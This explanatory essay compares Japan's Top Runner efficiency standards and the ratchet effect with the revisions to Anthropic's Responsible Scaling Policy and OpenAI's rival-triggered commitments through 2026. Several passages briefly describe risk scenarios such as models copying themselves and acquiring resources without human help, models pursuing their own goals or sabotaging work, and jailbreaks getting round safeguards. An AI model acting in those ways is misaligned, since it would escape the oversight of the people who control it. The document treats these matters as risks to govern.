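1. A working group measures the efficiency of all the products on the market in a category, with help from the industry.
2. It takes the best figure and adjusts it for the technical progress it expects.
3. The adjusted figure becomes the target for a year between three and ten years ahead.
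4. After the target year, each maker reports how many of each model it shipped in Japan and how efficient they were. The average, weighted by sales, must reach the target.
5. The government reviews the standard and the cycle starts again.

When setting targets, the working group ignores some very efficient products, such as custom-made ones, those that a company sells at a loss to improve its image, and those that use a rare technology with an uncertain future. It also adjusts targets for size. The energy-use target for televisions rises with screen size, because nobody could make a 21-inch television that met a target based on a 15-inch one.

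Only part of this cycle is automatic. Siderius and Nakagami (2012), in *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS*, found that a new target follows only if there is still room for improvement, and that the products they studied averaged six years between targets. If the committee does nothing, the old target stays in force.

### An example with three makers

Suppose three companies make air conditioners, and the best model on the market delivers 5.0 units of cooling per unit of electricity. If the working group adds 4 percent for expected progress, the target becomes 5.2.

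| Maker | Best model | Average now | Improvement needed in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.6 | 13% |
| B | 4.5 | 4.2 | 24% |
| C | 4.0 | 3.8 | 37% |

All three must improve, and C must improve the most. C can still sell a cheaper, less efficient machine, because only its average counts. If 60 percent of its sales score 5.5 and 40 percent score 4.75, its average is exactly 5.2. If A's best model scores 6.0 by then, the next target will start from 6.0.

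If A had kept its best model off the market, the target would have been 4 percent above B's best model, or 4.68, and A's average would have needed to rise by only 2 percent. Launching the model raised the target for A as well as its rivals, so A gains only if the higher target costs B and C much more than it costs A. That is plausible, because A can achieve most of the required improvement by selling more of a model it already makes, while B and C have to develop one. If their prices rise more than A's, A can win their customers.

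The Japanese government adds other rewards for efficient products. Shops display labels that rate some appliances from one to five stars, public bodies favour products that meet the standard, and efficient cars have qualified for lower taxes.

### Results against expectations

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 63% | 67.8% |
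| Small air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21% | 43% |
| Passenger cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |

The first-round figures for air conditioners and refrigerators come from Siderius and Nakagami, and the rest from Kim. The refrigerator percentages are cuts in electricity use, while those for cars and air conditioners are gains in output per unit of energy, which give a higher percentage for the same energy saving. A car that travels 48.8 percent farther on a litre uses about 33 percent less fuel over the same distance.

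Some of this progress would have happened anyway. The figure for cars includes four years before the programme began. In 2000, 40 percent of air conditioners and 47 percent of refrigerators already met the standards for 2004, so those targets may have been easy. The 55 percent improvement in refrigerators also probably overstates what households saved, because the first round used a less realistic test. The average model used 290 kilowatt-hours a year in 2004 by that test, but the second round, for which Japan had switched to a more realistic one, started from an average of 572 for 2005.

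The forecasts assume that people keep buying the same mix of sizes and types, so the shortfall in air conditioners could have occurred even if every maker met its target. Transformers, for example, improved by 13.1 percent instead of the expected 30.3 percent because buyers moved to larger ones.

Arakawa and Akimoto tried to separate the programme's effect on air conditioners from the existing trend. An earlier study had credited the programme with all the improvement since it began. They compared yearly gains in efficiency before, during and after each round:

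| Period | Average yearly improvement |
|---|---|
| 1988–1998, before the programme | 0.9% |
| 1999–2004, first target | 3.4% |
| Up to 2005, between targets | 0.2% |
| 2006–2010, second target | 2.6% |
| 2010–2013, after the second target | 0.1% |

Efficiency rose by about 18 percent in five years at the first round's rate, whereas it would have risen by less than 5 percent at the earlier rate. Other things changed in Japan over those years, but they are unlikely to explain the difference, because they would have had to speed up and stop twice on the programme's schedule.

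Arakawa and Akimoto found that the first standard had no clear effect on air conditioner prices, while the second raised them by about 19 percent, or some 21,000 yen in 2010. With future savings discounted at 3 percent a year, the two standards together save 13,700 yen per tonne of CO2 avoided, but the second alone costs 26,800 yen per tonne. By 2006 the main components were close to their technical limits. A standard that follows the best product can therefore keep tightening after its costs exceed its benefits, unless the committee decides to stop.

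Top Runner doesn't seem to tighten faster than ordinary minimum standards like the EU's, which every model must meet. Siderius and Nakagami compared the yearly improvements that each system required. For televisions they were 9.3 percent in Japan and 7.8 percent in the EU, for refrigerators 4.2 and 4.7 percent, and for air conditioners 3.9 and 10 percent. The comparison is rough because the tests and definitions differ, but it suggests that setting demanding targets and revising them matters more than basing them on the best product.

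### Why a good result can be costly

Maker A's temptation to hold back its best model is an example of the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes the same problem in economic planning, where officials almost always base future targets partly on current performance.

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models this as a two-period game between a planner and a firm that knows its own ability. Suppose the planner pays a factory 10 for each unit above a quota. The factory may be ordinary or efficient, and only its managers know which. Making *y* units costs an ordinary factory *y*²/2 and an efficient one *y*²/4, so at that price the ordinary factory maximizes its profit by making 10 units and the efficient one by making 20. The planner begins with a quota of 5, at which an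 ordinary factory just breaks even.

| Efficient factory's choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show its ability | Makes 20 with a quota of 5, profit 50 | Makes 20 with a quota of 10, profit 0 | 50 |
| Hide its ability | Makes 10 with a quota of 5, profit 25 | Makes 20 with a quota of 5, profit 50 | 75 |

If the factory makes 20 units in the first year, the planner learns that it is efficient and doubles the quota, which takes away all its profit. If it makes only 10, it loses 25 in the first year but gains 50 in the second. The factory benefits from hiding its efficiency as long as its managers value next year's profit at more than half of this year's.

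The example assumes that the planner takes low output as proof of an ordinary factory. In the full model, the planner knows that an efficient factory might be hiding and offers less generous terms in the second year, which makes hiding less rewarding. Depending on the numbers, the efficient factory hides always, never or some of the time. The planner can also discourage hiding by paying more per unit in the first year, and in this example a little over 14 would be enough.

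A promise to keep the quota at 5 would solve the factory's problem, since it could then make 20 units and earn 50 in both years. Freixas and colleagues show that a planner who can make binding promises never does worse than one who cannot. But a planner can change its mind, and a successor may not feel bound by the promise. Under Top Runner, makers get no such promise and are told from the start that the best product will set the next target.

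### Did Japanese makers hold back?

Outsiders cannot see the products that a company decides not to launch, so the evidence is indirect. Arakawa and Akimoto note that the most efficient air conditioners on the market kept improving after 2010, while average efficiency hardly changed. Makers worried mainly about the next target would have held back their best models and improved the average, because the best model sets that target.

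Manufacturers may have understated what they could achieve when the working groups were setting targets. The groups include industry representatives and depend on them for much of their information about what is technically possible. Refrigerator efficiency improved by nearly twice as much as expected in the first round and by about twice as much as expected in the second. Understated estimates from manufacturers would explain this, but so would a committee that set cautious targets.

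Competition was probably the main reason makers kept releasing better products. A maker that holds back its best model lowers the next target only if no rival launches something as good, and it loses sales in the meantime. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, adds that a firm may want a stricter standard because it raises rivals' costs. His example is the American appliance maker Whirlpool, which invested in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher rules.

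Puller modelled a regulator who sets the final standard after seeing what firms have invented. A monopolist facing this regulator invents nothing, and society gets 83 percent of the possible benefit, compared with 98 percent if the regulator fixes the standard beforehand. With two competing firms, society gets 99 percent even if the regulator can change the standard, because if either firm held back, the other could get ahead and push the standard up. These percentages depend on the numbers he chose. Competition also encourages less invention when firms can copy each other, and once 80 percent of each firm's invention leaks to its rival, neither invents anything.

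A leading maker in Japan therefore needs a lasting advantage, but one that its rivals can eventually match, because a unique patented technology is not supposed to set the standard. This restriction also limits the ratchet effect, because a company can sell a real breakthrough without immediately facing a target based on it, although its rivals avoid that target too.

Experiments also support the idea that competition matters. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, studied employers who could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Ratchet effects were substantial without labour-market competition and nearly disappeared with it. The study looked at competition for workers rather than customers, but in both cases someone who holds back can lose business to someone who doesn't.

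Weak penalties are another reason makers need not fear a harder target. The ministry acts only if a maker falls far below the standard, and only against companies that are large enough to matter and financially sound. It first gives advice, then publishes that advice, and may finally issue an order. Kim puts the maximum penalty at about a million yen, which is trivial for a large manufacturer. *Japan's Top Runner Programme*, an undated summary of the policy, reports that the government had never taken enforcement action because makers had always met the targets. The threat of public embarrassment seems to have been enough for well-known Japanese brands. Siderius and Nakagami doubted it would work as well on foreign or little-known companies.

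### What a market-led standard needs

Such a standard needs a measure that compares products fairly. Kilowatt-hours on a common test come close, but new features complicate the comparison. A television with a sharper picture uses more power, and the committee has to decide whether to allow for the difference. Computer standards limited the power used per calculation, and computers became so much faster that the targets stopped giving useful guidance. Siderius and Nakagami concluded that a fully automatic update is hardly possible for many products.

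The sales-weighted average also makes the results hard to check from outside the ministry. A laboratory can test a refrigerator, but it needs confidential sales figures to tell whether the maker has met its target. Siderius and Nakagami recommended setting a minimum efficiency for every model instead, which would be easier to enforce but would give makers less flexibility.

The programme also works only if at least one firm gains by leading and there is enough competition to stop the makers from agreeing to slow down together. If every maker benefits from delay, the best product doesn't improve and the target doesn't tighten. The programme has no separate measure of how much efficiency Japan needs. The same weakness would affect a promise to follow the best company in another field, such as Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard, because even the best company's product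 may not be good enough.

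## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models. The first version, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as Anthropic's own models became more dangerous. The company has revised the policy eight times since then. Its remaining promises to delay a model depend on what competitors do.

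### If X, then Y

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described the idea behind such policies in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. In one of his examples, X is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is ensuring that users cannot easily get that help. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on the promise, because it places little burden on developers if the model never arrives.

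Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed an early ability to act on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that if Anthropic's models reached a new level before its safeguards did, it would have to stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up, even if its competitors carried on. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was likely, and Anthropic would have consulted governments before invoking the exception.

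Anthropic ran the tests itself. It had to repeat them at least every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still needed a sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided the warning, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still have to grow another 1.5 times before the model became dangerous.

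| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | The autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint, and a general argument about risk replaces fixed tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers fewer kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Clauses about competitors replace the unilateral promise |
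| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New definition of the automated-research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, gains a say over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | The automated-research threshold becomes harder to meet |

### What happened as the triggers came near

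In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported a few breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to give the sixfold margin. It judged that none of these breaches had added much risk.

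Version 2.0 relaxed several rules that Anthropic had found hard to keep. It extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six because the company thought frequent deadlines led to rushed work. It also dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet predict capabilities that precisely. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches voluntarily. But a company that can rewrite a rule after missing it is under less pressure than Enel, which had to pay its bondholders more.

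A larger change concerned autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to acquire money and computing power, copy itself and keep running without human help. Under the 2023 policy, early signs of this ability would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which triggers more tests and faster preparation but does not automatically require new safeguards. In the changelog to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that it chose the original threshold while it was still working out what the threats were, and later concluded that such abilities did not justify ASL-3. The change probably did little harm, since ASL-3 came into force for a different reason seven months after Version 2.0.

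Another change in version 2.0 made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Previously, Anthropic had relied on tests specified in advance. If it could not make the case, the stronger safeguards applied. Uncertainty therefore led to stricter safeguards, much as a deadlock in the Security Council brought back the sanctions on Iran.

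In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels. Anthropic still planned ahead in this version of the policy, adding thresholds above those for ASL-3.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May and required ASL-3 security to protect the model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from fewer kinds of insider. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to every insider compromised by a state and to sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting help with weapons, which was more likely to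 come through a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights in any case.

Eight days later, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. It did so because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model had done so.

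The activation shows that the policy could impose real requirements. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a plan for four layers of protection: controls on who could use a model and how, classifiers that check questions and answers as they appear, slower monitoring of past use, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. In early 2025, the company's researchers reported that a version of these classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 percent. Anthropic released Opus 4 with classifiers for these weapons and tighter security for the weights.

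Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had lowered the security requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic's reasons for the change may be sound, but it could have given them in 2024, when it last revised the standard. A reader of the policy cannot tell whether Anthropic narrowed the requirement because the threat was small or because the original requirement would have delayed the release.

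Anthropic could still sell the model under the safeguards that took effect. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 already in place, so the episode did not test whether Anthropic would hold back a finished product for months while competitors took its customers.

### Why Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another trigger. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it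 released the previous model, and so did much of what the trigger required without declaring that the threshold had been crossed.

Two weeks later, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that ended the promise to keep the company's own risks acceptable whatever others did. Instead, for each capability threshold, it lists the measures Anthropic plans to take as a company and, separately, a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

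The company also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists public safety goals that are "not hard commitments". Each Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

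Anthropic did not loosen every commitment. It promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. This is a ratchet clause, although Anthropic can change the specific measures. The roadmap has a weaker version: Anthropic will "strive to avoid" lowering goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

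Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead, so a strict limit on one company's risk could increase total risk.

This argument depends on how rivals respond and on who is ahead. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one lab slowed down, its competitors slowed down too, though by less, so a pause by a single company was not wasted. A developer with a long lead could also pause for a while without being overtaken. The argument is strongest for a developer that is level with its rivals and whose rivals would not slow down in response.

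Critics replied that if the promise depended on rivals, Anthropic should have said so from the start. Anthropic had partly done so. The 2023 policy had its emergency exception, and a later version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had already created a similar danger without equivalent protection. But these were exceptions to a general rule, and in version 3.0 Anthropic itself describes the old promise as made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Employees, customers and legislators therefore had good reason to believe that the promise did not depend on rivals.

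The timing also supports the critics. Anthropic wrote that the case in which a careful developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. A release clause written in 2023 for that case would not yet have taken effect. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to become burdensome, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

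### Three clauses about competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains the promises that depend on rivals. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold. The table follows the wording of version 3.4.

| Scenario | Evidence required | Duty | Delay required? | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of the industry recommendations | Yes, of development and deployment, as needed | When Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
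| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that all competitors who have, or will soon have, a highly capable frontier model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as Anthropic's best efforts can assess it | Yes, of development and deployment, as needed | The delay ends when Anthropic meets that standard. There is no separate end date |
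| General upleveling | "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a safeguard that significantly improves on Anthropic's, and that Anthropic could match at similar or lower effort or cost | Make a significant effort to meet or exceed that standard | Not necessarily | No end stated |

Suppose Anthropic develops a highly capable model while its nearest rival, Company B, is two years behind. Anthropic must hold the model back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If Company B catches up and has excellent safeguards, Anthropic must match them and delay until it can. Then Company C develops a similar model but has poor safeguards. Because Anthropic no longer leads and not all its competitors have strong safety measures, neither duty to delay applies, even though the world has become more dangerous.

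The gap follows from the collective-action argument, since Anthropic thinks pausing alone would do no good once C arrives. But it means the least careful competitor determines whether Anthropic has promised to wait. Under the naval treaties of the 1930s, too, a single power building outside the limits could release all the others.

The standards of evidence also favour release. Anthropic needs clear evidence that it is ahead before the duty begins, but the duty ends as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant. The policy does not define "soon" or "significant". Competitors keep their most advanced models secret, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, in which case no duty arises. Version 2.0 had put the burden of proof the other way round, which is why doubt was enough for ASL-3 to take effect for Opus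 4.

General upleveling resembles Japan's Top Runner programme, but Anthropic decides for itself whether a rival's safeguard is better and whether it would cost too much to copy, and faces no deadline. Still, this is the easiest clause to satisfy honestly. If another company publishes a cheap and effective way to block jailbreaks, Anthropic has no obvious excuse for ignoring it.

Anthropic remains free to do more than Appendix A requires. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances if that made its models safer. Anthropic could already do so, and the statement does not oblige it to.

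### Doubling the rate of progress

The automated-research threshold is meant to detect when AI starts to speed up its own development, because other dangers could then arrive faster than safeguards against them. The 2024 and 2025 versions already had a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under version 2.2, reaching it would have required Anthropic to have at least ASL-4 security, which was intended to stop states from stealing the model.

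Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could do in one year what took two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that the pace of AI progress had doubled or that each researcher had become twice as productive. These differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to finish experiments.

Version 3.1 settled on progress as the measure and gave two ways to meet the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, since a company can speed up by hiring people or buying chips.

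Gains in AI compound, so doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years bring an 81-fold improvement, so the rate of progress has doubled if a single year brings about that much.

In version 3.4, Anthropic made the test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice the fastest rate the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to its research. Suppose that rate was 10 points a year on a capability index. Chips have since become scarce, so Anthropic would now expect only 6 points a year without AI, but with AI's help the index rises by 13. That would have met the test in version 3.1 because it is more than double 6, but it fails the test in version 3.4 because it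 is less than double 10.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, in which case progress would continue at a steady pace, without the runaway improvement that the threshold is supposed to detect. This fairly describes what the company wants to measure. But a steady pace that depends on AI still indicates how much of the research AI is doing, and Anthropic made the change when it was close to the threshold. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

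In May 2026, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Now a model meets it if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19. The lower level of harm makes the threshold easier to reach, but replacing a leading specialist takes more capability than giving significant help, and it is unclear which change matters more.

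### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, has reviewed Anthropic's evidence on automated research more than once. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusions on the subject. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could replace researchers.

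METR then gained much closer access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

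It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR said this lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

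METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Under that estimate, the threshold may not have been met. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18, and the actual rate would be only about 1.6 times that. But AI probably contributed to the earlier period too, which would make its true effect larger. The threshold depends on how fast a company would have moved without a tool it uses every day, which nobody can observe.

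METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check METR's reasoning in full. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, and it creates a problem for any trigger based on the pace of research, since the best measurements are also commercially valuable and possibly dangerous to publish.

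METR also reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures.

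In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. By November opinion was shifting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' new report as a sign that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

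### The threshold is met

Anthropic announced the result in a document for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law requires companies doing so to disclose their main risks. Zinner compared successive versions of the filing. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, basing this judgment on its overall pace and its expectations for later models, not on the performance of current ones.

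Anthropic had said in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Zinner points out that a trigger based on expectations can take effect earlier than one based on test results, because those results reflect research done months before. But such a trigger gives outsiders even less to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

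Anthropic's own plan for this threshold is to pursue ambitious security research and record all critical activity in AI development, with AI searching the records for threats from both people and models. The company will also examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. Its internal testers are supposed to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward schemes combined. The planned security projects began before the threshold was met; Anthropic reported their launch in April. The plan sets no deadlines, and Anthropic may continue training while the work is unfinished.

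The determination may also lead to more outside scrutiny. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic redacts important information, an independent reviewer must see the full report and publish an assessment. The last report appeared in August, so the next is due by February 2027. However, version 3.4 applies the requirement to models that cross the threshold, and Anthropic says it has met the threshold because of what it expects from future models, so it could argue that the requirement does not apply until one of them exists.

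Anthropic does not appear to have declared that any of the Appendix A scenarios apply. Its statement seems to bring the first scenario closer, since a company that expects such progress may "imminently develop" a highly capable model. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, which is hard to get when OpenAI and Google are working on similar systems. The matching clause would require strong evidence about the safety measures of every rival near that level. Unless Anthropic can establish one or the other, the threshold does not require it to delay anything.

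Under the 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration would have obliged Anthropic to have security strong enough to resist attacks by states, or to stop. Version 3.4 recommends similar security to the whole industry. So by November 2026, announcing that the threshold had been met committed the company to much less than it would have 18 months earlier. The announcement may even have had commercial value, because investors could read it as a sign of rapid progress.

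In the days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Version 3.4 seems to have remained the latest into early December, but another may follow. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the 2 November filing, Anthropic was considering a revision to keep people in control of developing its most advanced models, and said it did not intend to let Claude design new ones entirely by itself without effective human supervision, even if that became technically possible.

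## OpenAI's clauses triggered by progress and by rivals

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay a model no longer apply once a careless competitor catches up. By contrast, OpenAI promised in 2018 that if a careful competitor came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that competitor. OpenAI later agreed with Microsoft that Microsoft's rights would change once OpenAI reached AGI. It also wrote a safety framework that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI doesn't appear to have acted on any of these three clauses. OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause in April 2026.

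### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it committed "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. The details would depend on case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

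Taken literally, the promise would have ended OpenAI's own attempt to build AGI, which is more than any commitment in Anthropic's policy requires. But OpenAI would first have to decide whether the other project was safety-conscious, how close it was to AGI and whether it was ahead of OpenAI, because the Charter names nobody else to do so. If OpenAI makes no decision, it carries on competing. Even if it clearly found that the conditions were met, the two organisations would still have to negotiate what assistance meant.

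The two-year figure is also hard to apply. A better-than-even chance over two years means a steady chance of more than about 29 percent a year, and no test of a model produces such a number. The example also applies to one project at a time. If two rivals each have an independent 40 percent chance of building AGI within two years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent, yet neither meets the condition. The promise is therefore least likely to take effect in a close race among several companies, when the danger it describes would be greatest.

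OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly that any rival was close to triggering its promise. In 2023, it did cite the promise as a reason to trust the company, listing it with the cap on investors' returns as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. It has since removed the cap. OpenAI probably came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and approached Anthropic about a merger. That approach came out of a leadership crisis and does not seem to have been based on a belief that Anthropic was close to AGI.

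Some critics think the condition has already been met. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises a blog post which notes that Altman's forecasts put AGI about two years away and that OpenAI's main models trailed those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a leaderboard compares released models on particular tasks, and a small lead there does not show which company will build AGI first. Altman's forecasts were also not about a specific competitor. But OpenAI has never published a better way to judge, so it cannot easily show that the critics are wrong.

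*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, listed new commitments but left out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That wording would let OpenAI help a rival while still competing with it. Euronews (2026) took the change to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but his post did not mention the old promise. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page still linked to it in November. OpenAI apparently has not withdrawn or repeated the promise.

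One reasonable objection to the promise is that if the two leading projects joined forces, one organisation might control the most powerful technology in the world. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Brockman had earlier taken a different line. *An Open Letter*, from the campaign Not For Private Gain, quotes him as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The risk of concentrated power was just as easy to see in 2018, when the same Charter warned against it.

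The letter's signatories wanted to hold OpenAI to its articles of incorporation, which they believed created an enforceable duty to the public. The promise to assist a rival would be harder to enforce, because the rival has no contract with OpenAI and could not sue as a bondholder could. State attorneys general oversee charities, including the foundation that controls OpenAI, but they would have to prove that the company broke its promise even though it never defined the main terms.

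### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed about $13 billion. It received a licence to OpenAI's technology and later a share of OpenAI's revenue. The licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The exclusion was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the control of a nonprofit board instead of an investor.

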